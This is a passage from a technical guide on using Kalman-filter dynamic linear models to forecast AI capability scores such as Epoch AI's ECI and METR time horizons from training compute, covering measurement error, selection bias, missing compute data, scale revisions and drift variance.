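For a 95% interval, the divisor is 3.92. The examples below use Epoch AI's scores from data of 1 September 2026, published before the Bayesian fit. Their intervals came from bootstrapping, but the arithmetic is the same.

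| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The conversion works badly for lopsided intervals. Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so the upper limit was about four times as far from the estimate as the lower one. The formula gives a variance of 27 but wrongly treats errors in both directions as equally likely. Repeating the analysis without such models would show whether the results depend on them.

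GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of two anchors. Epoch AI fits the model on an arbitrary raw scale, then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. GPT-5's capability is still uncertain, but the rescaling moves the uncertainty about the anchors into every other model's score. If the raw fit places GPT-5 5% too close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, setting that gap to 20 points stretches the whole scale. A model that should score 170 then scores 172.1, and one that should score 110 scores 108.9. On a plot against compute, this error makes the slope 5% too steep, and adding more models doesn't average it out.

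Benchmarks also create shared errors. If the fit overestimates how hard a benchmark is, every model that did well on it gets too high a score. Suppose two models' scores each have a measurement variance of 3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The difference between the scores and their average then both have a variance of 2.4, whereas independent errors would give 6 for the difference and 1.5 for the average. An analyst who assumes independence will therefore be too unsure about changes from one model to the next and too confident about the level of the trend line.

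Shared errors are probably worse for time horizons, because these all come from one organisation's tasks. Costa calculates that the audit's measurements, most of them METR's, are about as concentrated as if they came equally from 1.85 sources.

The published intervals don't include correlations between models' scores. To get them, an analyst has to rerun the ECI model, whose specification Epoch AI has published, and calculate the covariances between scores from the simulated values. For models with the same release date, these covariances go into V. An error that persists across dates can enter the state as an extra coefficient with no drift. For the stretching error, for example, the matching entry in F is the distance of the model's score from 130.

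The scatter around the line tends to come out too large if one instead runs the filter on many simulated sets of scores and pools the results, much as Epoch AI refits its trend to each of 500 bootstrap samples. The original scores already contain measurement error, and each simulated set adds more.

Analysts who have the raw test results instead of an index can model the structure of the errors directly. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, provides hierarchical Bayesian software for nested results, such as a model's repeated attempts at each of several tasks. The software is designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

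### The part of V that intervals leave out

A narrow interval doesn't mean that a model lies close to the scaling relation. For model i, the observation variance is

V(i) = s(i)² + τ²

where s(i)² is the measurement variance from the interval and τ² is the variance of real differences between models. With the first term alone, the filter treats a well-run training project as evidence that the relation has moved.

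Some real differences in scores come from the inference budget, the computation a model uses for each answer. OpenAI's Pro versions use more than the standard versions. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points higher than the standard versions released on the same days. Training compute probably explains little of these gaps.

Later training can matter more. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on V3 with comparatively little further compute. R1 scored 139.7, while V3, released less than a month earlier, scored 133.1. Such a gain is scatter if only one developer trains models this way, but it marks a shift in the relation between compute and score once the whole industry does. An analyst can't tell which is happening from the first example.

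Developers also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, while several did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 on software, so a change in the mix of benchmarks could reverse the two models' order.

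Estimating τ² by subtracting the average measurement variance from the variance of the scores around a fitted line can give a negative value, which is impossible for a variance. In Epoch AI's September data, the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release have a variance of about 1.3 around a straight line in time. Their average measurement variance, calculated from the published intervals, is about 2.0, so the estimate of τ² is about −0.7.

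Shared errors are one likely reason, because they widen every interval but shift the scores together, adding little scatter around the line. The choice of models is another, because models that set records are more alike than models in general. A sound estimate of τ² needs a broader set of models and the covariances between their errors. It also has to be made jointly with the drift variance, and it may not be possible to separate the two using a short record.

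### What selecting record-setters does

Epoch AI fits its trend to record-setting models because it aims to predict the next record. That is reasonable for that purpose, but selecting models this way distorts estimates of how capability depends on compute.

Keeping only record-setting models removes most of the ordinary variation in scores. On 9 July 2026, for example, OpenAI and Meta released four models between them, with scores from 154.3 to 161.1, and none set a record. Record scores also tend to overstate capability, because a model is more likely to set a record when its measurement error is positive. If two models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the higher score will be 1.0 point above their true capability on average.

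Including only record-setting models also makes the fitted line too flat. A model trained with little compute can set a record only if it scores unusually well for its compute, while one trained with a great deal can do so with an ordinary score. The low-compute models in the sample are therefore mostly unusually strong for their compute, and the high-compute models are more typical.

Selection can produce drift by itself. Suppose the scores of models with similar compute have a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of five models will be 3.5 points above the line, and the best of twenty will be 5.6 points above it. If the number of serious competitors grows from five to twenty, the frontier rises by 2.1 points even though the relation between compute and capability has not changed.

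It is better to fit the relation to every model with usable data, including those that scored lower than expected. A forecaster can then predict the record score by simulating the scores of all models expected in a period and taking the highest.

### Where the compute figures are missing

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from compute and capability, but found the public record inadequate for this and audited the record instead. The audit stops at 12 August 2026. Costa chose its 62 systems for their historical importance or their usefulness to the planned analysis, so the counts describe this sample, not the whole industry. All seven systems with both compute and capability measurements are closed, as the table shows.

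| Systems | Compute and METR 50% horizon | Horizon only | Compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| 35 open-weight | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 systems, including every closed system (one whose developer keeps its parameters private) in the sample from 2026. The seven complete cases also cluster in time, so even a line that fits them well can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

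The ECI covers many open-weight models whose compute is public, so using it in place of the horizon helps, except at the frontier. In a discussion of the index's launch, Epoch AI noted that compute data were much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, and that evaluators prioritized frontier models and covered smaller ones less thoroughly. The most thoroughly tested models therefore tend to have the poorest compute data.

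When a score is missing, the Kalman filter skips the update. When a compute figure is missing, x is unknown, so F can't be formed and the score can't be used to update the level and the slope. Dropping these models is the simplest solution, but it can bias the estimates because the gaps are related to how the models perform for their compute. They depend on the developer, the date and whether the system is closed.

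Suppose that closed models score 6 points higher than open-weight models with the same compute, and that the relation between compute and score never changes for either group. Early in the record, half the models with known compute are closed, so the fitted level lies 3 points above the open-weight line. Closed developers then stop disclosing compute, so all the new data points are open-weight models and the fitted level falls by 3 points. In the filter's output, this looks like a decline in the score models reach with a given amount of compute, but it comes entirely from the change in disclosure.

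Adding an indicator for closed systems to F removes this error as long as the gap is constant and some closed models have compute figures. For recent closed models, an analyst can enter a range of plausible compute values based on hardware, training time or the developer's spending, and report how the results change across that range. Guessing compute from a model's capability would be circular, because it assumes the relation the analyst is trying to estimate.

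### Errors in the compute figures

Many of the available figures are outside estimates. Errors in the estimated compute flatten the fitted slope, unlike errors in the score, which only add scatter. If the recorded log compute equals the true value plus an independent error, the slope that least squares recovers is on average

true slope × S² / (S² + u²)

where S² is the variance of true log compute across the models and u² is the variance of the error. The reason is that some of the models with the highest recorded compute are there because of an overestimate. Their scores are those of smaller models, so the right-hand end of the line is too low. The same happens in reverse at the left-hand end.

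Suppose the true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, or 0.48 on the log scale. The fitted slope is 9.1 if the models' log compute has a standard deviation of 1.5, and 7.1 if the standard deviation is 0.75. A filter that lets the slope drift relies mostly on recent models. If these span a narrower range of compute than earlier ones did, or if developers reveal less and the estimates get worse, the slope will appear to fall even if the true slope is constant.

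Some compute figures have a different kind of error. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, an analyst may assign it the average compute of similar models, and the true value scatters around that estimate. This adds slope² × u² to the variance of the score without flattening the slope. In the example, the added variance is 100 × 0.23 = 23, several times the measurement variance of most recent ECI scores. A model with such a figure should therefore move the line much less than one whose developer disclosed its compute.

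When errors of the first kind are large, the analyst can treat true compute as another unknown. The forecast then contains the product of an unknown slope and an unknown x, which the standard Kalman filter can't handle but simulation can. The analyst draws possible compute values for all the models, runs the filter on each set, and gives more weight to the sets under which the observed scores were more probable. Without these weights, the procedure only adds more error to the compute figures and flattens the slope further.

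The analyst also needs one definition of training compute. If some figures cover only the main training run and others include later reinforcement learning, they aren't comparable. This matters most for reasoning models, because their later training can use a substantial amount of compute.

### When the scale changes

A dynamic linear model assumes that a one-point difference in score means the same thing throughout the record. Costa tested this for two changes of measure by regressing models' scores on the new version against their scores on the old one. If the slope is 1, the two scales differ only by a constant; otherwise, the same two models are a different number of points apart on the new scale.

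Seven systems had results on both METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and its successor, 1.1. The link slope, in doublings, was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. If an analyst used the old version for early models and the new version for later ones, the slope against compute would rise by about a fifth at the join. A doubling time of 207 days would become 172 days from the rescaling alone. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, and as with compute, errors in them would tend to pull the link slope down.

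Costa's other example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Six systems had scores on both. The link slope was 1.312 on raw percentages, 1.984 on logarithms of the scores and 0.976 on log-odds, where the interval ran from 0.793 to 1.159. An analyst could therefore infer a large change in slope or almost none from the same twelve scores, depending on the scale. Even a slope near 1 would not make MMLU-Pro the same test as MMLU, because it has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning.

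Comparisons this small can miss moderate changes. With six or seven systems, Costa's tests have an 80% chance of detecting a departure only when the log-odds slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 common systems. An estimated slope close to 1 therefore doesn't rule out a distortion as large as the drift a forecaster hopes to measure.

The ECI can change without a new version number. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can move even if nobody has retested it, and Epoch AI says it may also revisit the anchors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 in Lee's comparison, published after GPT-6 Astra's release. Lee put Astra at 166, but Epoch AI listed it at 169 by the time Claude Fable 5.2 set the next record of 174, reported in November in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart,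 2026). At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, three points equal eleven weeks of frontier progress. An analyst who adds new scores to an old download could mistake such a revision for drift.

Anthropic publishes its own version of Epoch AI's index, which uses Epoch AI's method but adds internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. Despite the similar names, the two indices have different scales, so their values don't belong in the same column.

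The safest rule is to take all scores from one version of one scale, downloaded on one day, and download the whole record again for each new analysis. When older models have results only on an old version, the analyst needs to convert them using models scored on both versions, and include the uncertainty of that conversion in the forecast. For the METR revision, that means allowing for any slope between about 1.0 and 1.4.

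### A data table for the model

The table below lists the columns that a dynamic linear model of compute and capability requires. The record has one row for each model in each tested configuration. It has no column for τ², which measures differences between models, because the analyst estimates τ² from all the rows.

| Column | What to record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Name, reasoning setting, tools, inference budget | Separates a better model from a more generous test |
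| Base model | The earlier model it builds on, if any | Identifies rows that share training compute |
| Release date | Day of public release | Sets the drift variance between rows |
| Developer and access | Company; closed or open-weight | Guards against shifts in who discloses compute |
| Score | ECI, or base-2 logarithm of the time horizon | The outcome, y |
| Scale version | Version, download date, treatment of perfect scores | Keeps revisions from looking like drift |
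| Measurement variance | (Width/3.29)² for a 90% interval, (width/3.92)² for a 95% interval; horizons in logarithms first | The part of V that evaluators report |
| Shared errors | Evaluator, benchmarks used, covariance with other rows | Fills in the rest of the matrix V |
| Log compute | Base-10 logarithm of training operations, minus the chosen origin; blank if unknown | The input, x |
| Compute coverage | Main run only, or later training as well | Keeps the meaning of x constant |
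| Compute error | Standard deviation on the log scale, and whether the figure is disclosed, calculated or a best guess | Corrects the slope or widens V |
| Reason for a blank | Undisclosed, or not yet estimated | Shows whether the gaps follow a pattern |
| Record on release | Yes or no | Allows a comparison of frontier models with the full sample |

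## How far the relation has moved, and how to model the movement

The data table supplies every input to the filter except the drift variance, W. An analyst can't measure W directly and has to judge it from how far scaling relations have moved in the past. That judgment should exclude the changes in published coefficients that arose because researchers fitted their curves differently. It should also exclude real movement so steady that it belongs in the central forecast rather than in the spread around it.

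### When only the fitting method changes

The best-known revision of a scaling relation concerns how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put the exponent at about 0.5. Given ten times the compute, a developer would build a model 5.4 times larger under the first exponent but only 3.2 times larger under the second, leaving more compute for training on additional text. Hoffmann's team supported the new rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget.

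Developers who adopted Chinchilla's recipe did get better models for their compute, but Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed much of the gap between the two exponents to the 2020 study's small models and its omission of embedding parameters from the count. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then arrived at the newer one by correcting the compute counted for the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimiser for each model size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one of the 2022 Chinchilla paper's three estimates and found that the published curve fitted the data poorly and had implausibly narrow confidence intervals.

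An analyst who ran a filter over the published exponents in date order would have attributed a fall of 0.23 in two years to drift. A drift variance estimated from published values will therefore tend to be too large. It is safer to refit the whole record with one procedure and measure the remaining movement.

### Efficiency gains as a rising level

Algorithmic progress means that developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If methods improve by a factor g, a new model performs like an old-style model with g times its compute, so the whole line rises by

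β × log10(g)

where β is the slope in points per tenfold increase in compute. A threefold yearly gain adds 0.48β points a year, which is 4.8 points when β is 10.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, which roughly matches the threefold figure.

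The capability scale behind the ECI allows a more recent estimate. Ho and colleagues first estimated the slope of capability against compute with methods held fixed. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the four models in each family share the same recipe and differ mainly in compute. They averaged the three slopes, measured how far each frontier model stood above a line with that slope, and tracked how fast that gap grew. Their central estimate was a sixfold efficiency gain a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

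Much of that wide range disappears when the results are expressed in the units a dynamic linear model uses. The table converts them to ECI points, using the original capability estimates of the two models that now fix the scale.

| Family that supplies the slope | Points per tenfold compute | Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly rise in level, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 9.9 | 5-fold | 7.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | 11.0 | 4-fold | 6.2 |
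| LLaMA 3.1 | 6.6 | 20-fold | 9.5 |
| Average slope | 9.2 | 6-fold | 7.1 |

The efficiency gains differ by a factor of five, but the rises in level differ by a factor of only 1.5. When the slope is shallow, each point takes a lot of compute to gain, so a similar rise in points corresponds to a much larger efficiency gain. The analyst should therefore take the movement from the last column. Those figures still have statistical error, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope, which they could not explain.

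A steady rise of seven points a year needs its own term in the state equation, and W should cover only the variation around that average. A random walk has no direction, so a filter with only a random-walk level forecasts no rise. With one score a quarter and a gain of 0.28, its forecasts would settle more than six points too low. Suppose the yearly efficiency gain averages sixfold and lies between 3.8-fold and 9.5-fold in two years out of three. With β at 10, the yearly rise then has a standard deviation of two points, which gives a drift variance of 4 a year, or 1 a quarter. The range from 1 to 50 belongs in the prior rather than in W, because it describes uncertainty about a single average.

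All of this assumes that better methods help small and large models equally. Ho and colleagues make that assumption because they lack data, and warn that progress might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a good reason to doubt it. Earlier work implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the period's main innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for a gain of less than tenfold, and they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers. The two have different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

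In a dynamic linear model, such a change shifts the slope. Suppose a new architecture is worth twice the compute at 10^22 operations and ten times the compute at 10^26. With β at 10, scores rise by 3 points at the low end and 10 at the high end, so the slope increases by 1.75. Gundlach and colleagues found little such effect for many of the other innovations they tested. This suggests that the slope stays nearly constant for years and shifts when the architecture changes, a pattern that a model with a small, constant slope variance describes badly.

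### The acceleration that came with reasoning models

The clearest recent movement dates from 2024. Epoch AI looked for it in an April 2026 study using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted each of the eight candidate curves to the data up to a cutoff and scored it mainly on models from the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated both steps.

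On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best. They differed in level as well as slope, with the reasoning line starting higher. Epoch AI's main conclusions held up under four ways of choosing the data, one of which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that the change came in a single break.

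WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. A drift variance estimated from them may be too large for other kinds of work.

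In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI puts the ECI's growth at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the other. OpenAI's o1-preview shows a similar step, scoring 6.7 points more than the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was a rise in the level because, as Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis, it did not require much more training compute.

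Faster growth in compute probably doesn't explain the steeper line. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity is not the same as training compute, but its growth slowed, whereas the explanation requires compute growth to speed up. If frontier training compute kept growing about 4.5-fold a year and β is 9.2, compute contributes about 6 points a year to either line. That leaves 8 points a year for better methods on the reasoning line and almost nothing on the other. The second figure is hard to believe, given the seven points a year that Ho and colleagues found over a period covering both kinds of model. Both figures depend heavily on β and on how fast the record-setters' own compute grew.

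### A second acceleration in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the ECI. Epoch AI's September trend predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record was about six points above the trend and at the upper edge of the interval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so a second developer has reached about the same level. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score notable but "just one data point".

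Chance and revisions to the index make Fable 5.2's six-point surplus less striking. If four successive records each have a 5% chance of landing above their band, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Refitting the index has also changed existing scores. GPT-6 Astra's score was revised by three points, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, by Mantell and Stewart (2026). If Fable 5.2's score reflects a similar upward revision, two or three of its six surplus points come from refitting. The switch to the Bayesian method had a smaller effect, moving scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

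The longer run of records is similarly mixed. The top score rose 13.7 points in the 13 months to October 2025 and 23.7 points in the next 13, about 1.7 times as fast. But GPT-5 Pro, whose score ends the first period and starts the second, was two points below Epoch AI's fitted line, which makes the first period look slower and the second faster. Using the line's value at that date instead gives rises of 15.8 and 21.6 points. Subtracting another two or three points from the second rise for revisions leaves it only about a fifth larger than the first.

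METR's estimate for a single company, Anthropic, is higher. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, with access to internal benchmark results, compute and staffing data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

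METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't refit the trend with a different method, as researchers did to resolve the dispute over the 2020 and 2022 exponents.

Only METR's ratios carry over to the public index, because Epoch AI cautions that the absolute size of an ECI slope means nothing, while a relative change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. Multiplying 14 points a year by those ratios gives 27 points a year with the Anthropic figure and 20 with the figure for all developers. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If compute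 still contributes about 6 points a year, the growth of the level has risen from 8 points a year to 21 (Anthropic) or 14 (all developers). With the Anthropic figure, a 1.9-fold speed-up in capability would thus be a 2.6-fold speed-up in the part the state equation has to describe.

The choice of index also mattered earlier in the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps on its own), while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the high end.

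It is also unclear whether the movement is a step or a steeper trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single step at Mythos and that the rate has not changed since, but thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The forecast depends heavily on which it is. A five-point step keeps capability five points above the old trend line, whereas a rise in the rate from 14 to 20 points a year widens the gap by six points every year.

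### Putting a number on the drift variance

For the level, the efficiency estimates suggested a drift variance of about 1 a quarter around a steady rise. The reasoning-model episode shows that the rate of rise can change as well, and it supplies a rough figure for how much. Between March 2023 and September 2026, about three and a half years, the yearly rate changed once, by 8 points. If a random walk produced that change, its variance per year is about

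8² / 3.5 = 18

in units of (points a year) squared. The square root is 4.3, so under this estimate the growth rate typically changes by about four points a year within a year.

One change is very little to base a variance on. With a second change of the same size, the estimate would be 37, and with no change it would be zero. The estimate also depends on how the analyst fits the lines. In an earlier analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI put the two rates at 8 and 15 points, which lowers the squared change from 64 to 49 and spreads it over a longer period. The figure of 18 also attributes the whole change to methods, which is right only if compute contributed the same amount to both rates.

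Recent forecasts suggest that analysts are more likely to set the variance too low than too high. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their model is far more detailed than a dynamic linear model, and they follow the field closely. METR's estimate may turn out too high, in which case the model did better than it now appears. Even so, a miss of that size is a reason for an analyst choosing W to widen the prior.

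### What each state equation implies

The simplest choice is a random walk for the level alone. Its variance after k quarters is kW, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of time.

If the slope follows a random walk instead, the drift variance for a model with log compute x is x²kW. Frontier models use more compute over time, so x grows as the drift accumulates, and the spread widens faster than it does when the level drifts.

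A local linear trend gives the level a growth rate g that can itself drift:

level(t) = level(t−1) + g(t−1) + w_L(t)

g(t) = g(t−1) + w_g(t)

A shock to g raises the level in every later quarter. A shock that arrives j quarters before the end of the forecast therefore counts j times, and its variance counts j² times. Adding up the shocks over k quarters gives

W_g × k(k − 1)(2k − 1)/6

which for long forecasts grows with the cube of time.

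To make the three comparable, each drift variance in the table is set so that drift alone produces a standard deviation of 2 points after one year. For the level, that variance is 1 a quarter, as in the efficiency example. For the local linear trend, it follows from the variance of 18 above, with no separate shocks to the level. The middle row assumes that the frontier is now at x = 1 and moves out by 0.65 a year.

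| What drifts | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Slope against compute | 2.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Growth rate of the level | 2.0 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

A year of data would hardly distinguish a model with a drifting level from one with a drifting growth rate, but their five-year spreads differ by a factor of six. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise 70 points in five years. The 90% band from drift alone would be about ±7 points around that rise if the level drifts and ±44 points if the growth rate drifts. Uncertainty about today's growth rate widens both bands, and its effect also grows with the length of the forecast. An analyst who reports a long-range band without naming the state equation omits the assumption that most affects the band.

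The remaining options deal with sudden changes. In a planned intervention, the analyst learns of a change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, from a source other than the scores, and adds extra variance to the state once, at that date. The filter then adjusts quickly to the next few scores and returns to normal. The spread of long-range forecasts stays as it was, because the model does not account for future changes of this kind.

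Heavy-tailed shocks do allow for that. Suppose that the growth rate has a 1-in-14 chance of jumping each quarter, in line with the one jump seen in fourteen quarters, and that the jumps have a standard deviation of 8 points a year. The variance at every horizon is the same as in the last row of the table, but the forecast has a different shape. There is a 74% chance that the growth rate doesn't change in the next year, and a 23% chance that it doesn't change for five years. Normal shocks spread the same variance over many moderate changes. Jumps look closer to the history so far. The simple Kalman filter can't be used with them, but Harrison and Stevens proposed a workaround in 1976. They run several filters side by side, each with a different assumption about when a jump occurred, and weight them by how well they predict.

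A regime model lets the relation switch between a few fixed states. With the two observed rates of 6 and 14 points a year, its five-year forecast could fall up to 40 points below the straight extension of the current trend but could never rise above it. The model would therefore rule out the acceleration that METR estimates. The analyst can add a faster regime, but the existing data can't determine its rate, so the upper part of the forecast would depend almost entirely on the rate the analyst chose.

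In all of these models, the best forecast of future growth is the current rate or something between rates already seen. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth could reinforce itself, and the model would need to include an expected increase in g. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. This is a reason to run a version with self-reinforcing growth as an alternative, but weak support for making it the default, since the evidence comes from one company and outsiders can't inspect most of it.

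### The cost of treating a step as drift

Suppose the level jumps by 7 points, about the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the analyst uses an ordinary random-walk level with W = 1 and V = 9. For a model at x = 0, the gain settles at 0.28, so each new score closes 28% of the remaining gap and leaves 72% of it. After four scores, the share still unabsorbed is

0.72⁴ = 0.27

or 1.9 of the 7 points. The first four forecasts after the jump are too low by 7, 5.0, 3.6 and 2.6 points on average. If only one model a quarter has a usable compute figure, the filter needs a year to absorb three-quarters of a change that OpenAI announced on the first day.

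To intervene, the analyst adds 49 to the variance of the level at the date of the change, which amounts to expecting a shift of around 7 points in either direction. The next gain is then 0.85, so the estimated level misses only 15% of the jump after one score and 7% after two. The risk is that nothing has changed, in which case the same gain puts 85% of the next score's random error into the estimated level, three times the usual share.

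The step can also distort the estimate of W. A single 7-point jump spread over fourteen quarters looks like a drift variance of 3.5 a quarter. A filter with that variance has a long-run gain of 0.46, so forecasts that at first adjusted too slowly to the jump go on to react too strongly to noise long after it. The filter's five-year drift spread also nearly doubles, from 4.5 to 8.4 points.

### Can anyone date a break in time?

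The argument for modelling breaks is that AI methods seem to change in identifiable steps. Reasoning models, for example, had a release date, used a known technique and produced a visible jump. Epoch AI's separate lines fit better than a single straight line on three of four measures. A model with smooth drift would represent these steps as a gradual change that apparently never took place.

But estimates of the break date disagree. Ho and colleagues' search for a single breakpoint put it in April 2024, with the slope rising 1.95-fold. Epoch AI's earlier analysis also dated the ECI's break to April 2024, but dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Part of the disagreement may come from whether the fitted line is allowed to jump. The two lines in Epoch AI's September 2026 update, extended backwards, cross in early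 February 2024. A method that requires the two segments to meet tends to place the break near that crossing, seven months before the first reasoning model, while a method that allows a jump can place it at that model's release.

Real-time detection is harder still. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. When growth in every model's capability doubled and noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. It also gave false alarms in 38% of tests with no change, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Detection took about four times as long at four times the baseline noise as at half the baseline. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

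Fable 5.2's score is at the edge of its band, and forecasters would have found the scores from autumn 2024 about as ambiguous. On Epoch AI's figures, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September, inside the 90% band of about 127 to 138 around the line for non-reasoning models. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, more than three points above the top of the band. A forecaster could still have read that as a one-time jump, because a change in slope takes several more releases to show up.

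Finance has studied this problem for longer. In *Predictive Regressions with Time-Varying Coefficients*, Dangl and Halling (2011) fitted dynamic linear models to monthly US stock returns from 1937 to 2002, using only information that an investor would have had at the time. Models with random-walk coefficients predicted better than models with constant coefficients, and also better than models whose coefficients tended to return to an average. Dangl and Halling attribute the second result to the random walk having fewer parameters to estimate. The studies they review often found breaks in stock returns but disagreed about when they happened. One study found that regime models predicted new data very poorly because estimates of the timing and size of the shift were unreliable. Dangl and Halling's gradual model, by contrast, adjusted to a real break, a 1982 change in the rules on share buybacks.

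This is good evidence for drift as a default, but it comes from nearly 800 monthly observations. A monthly filter with a gain of 0.28 absorbs most of a step change within half a year. The compute record provides only a few usable scores a year, so the same filter would lag by a year or more. Dangl and Halling say that doubts about the random walk might matter more when data arrive less often.

A reasonable starting model for AI data has a level with its own growth rate, occasional large shocks to that rate, and a slope that barely moves unless the architecture changes. The analyst should plan an intervention only when evidence other than the scores points to a new training method, and should record the intervention's date and size before seeing how later models perform. A break chosen afterwards to improve the fit will make the remaining drift look smaller than it would have looked to a forecaster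 at the time.

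## Splitting the forecast variance into its parts

Once an analyst has chosen a state equation and values for V and W, the forecast variance can be split into estimation uncertainty, future drift and observation variance. The future drift term doesn't capture all of the variance due to drift, because past drift makes today's coefficients harder to estimate and so adds to the estimation uncertainty.

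### The variance of a forecast k steps ahead

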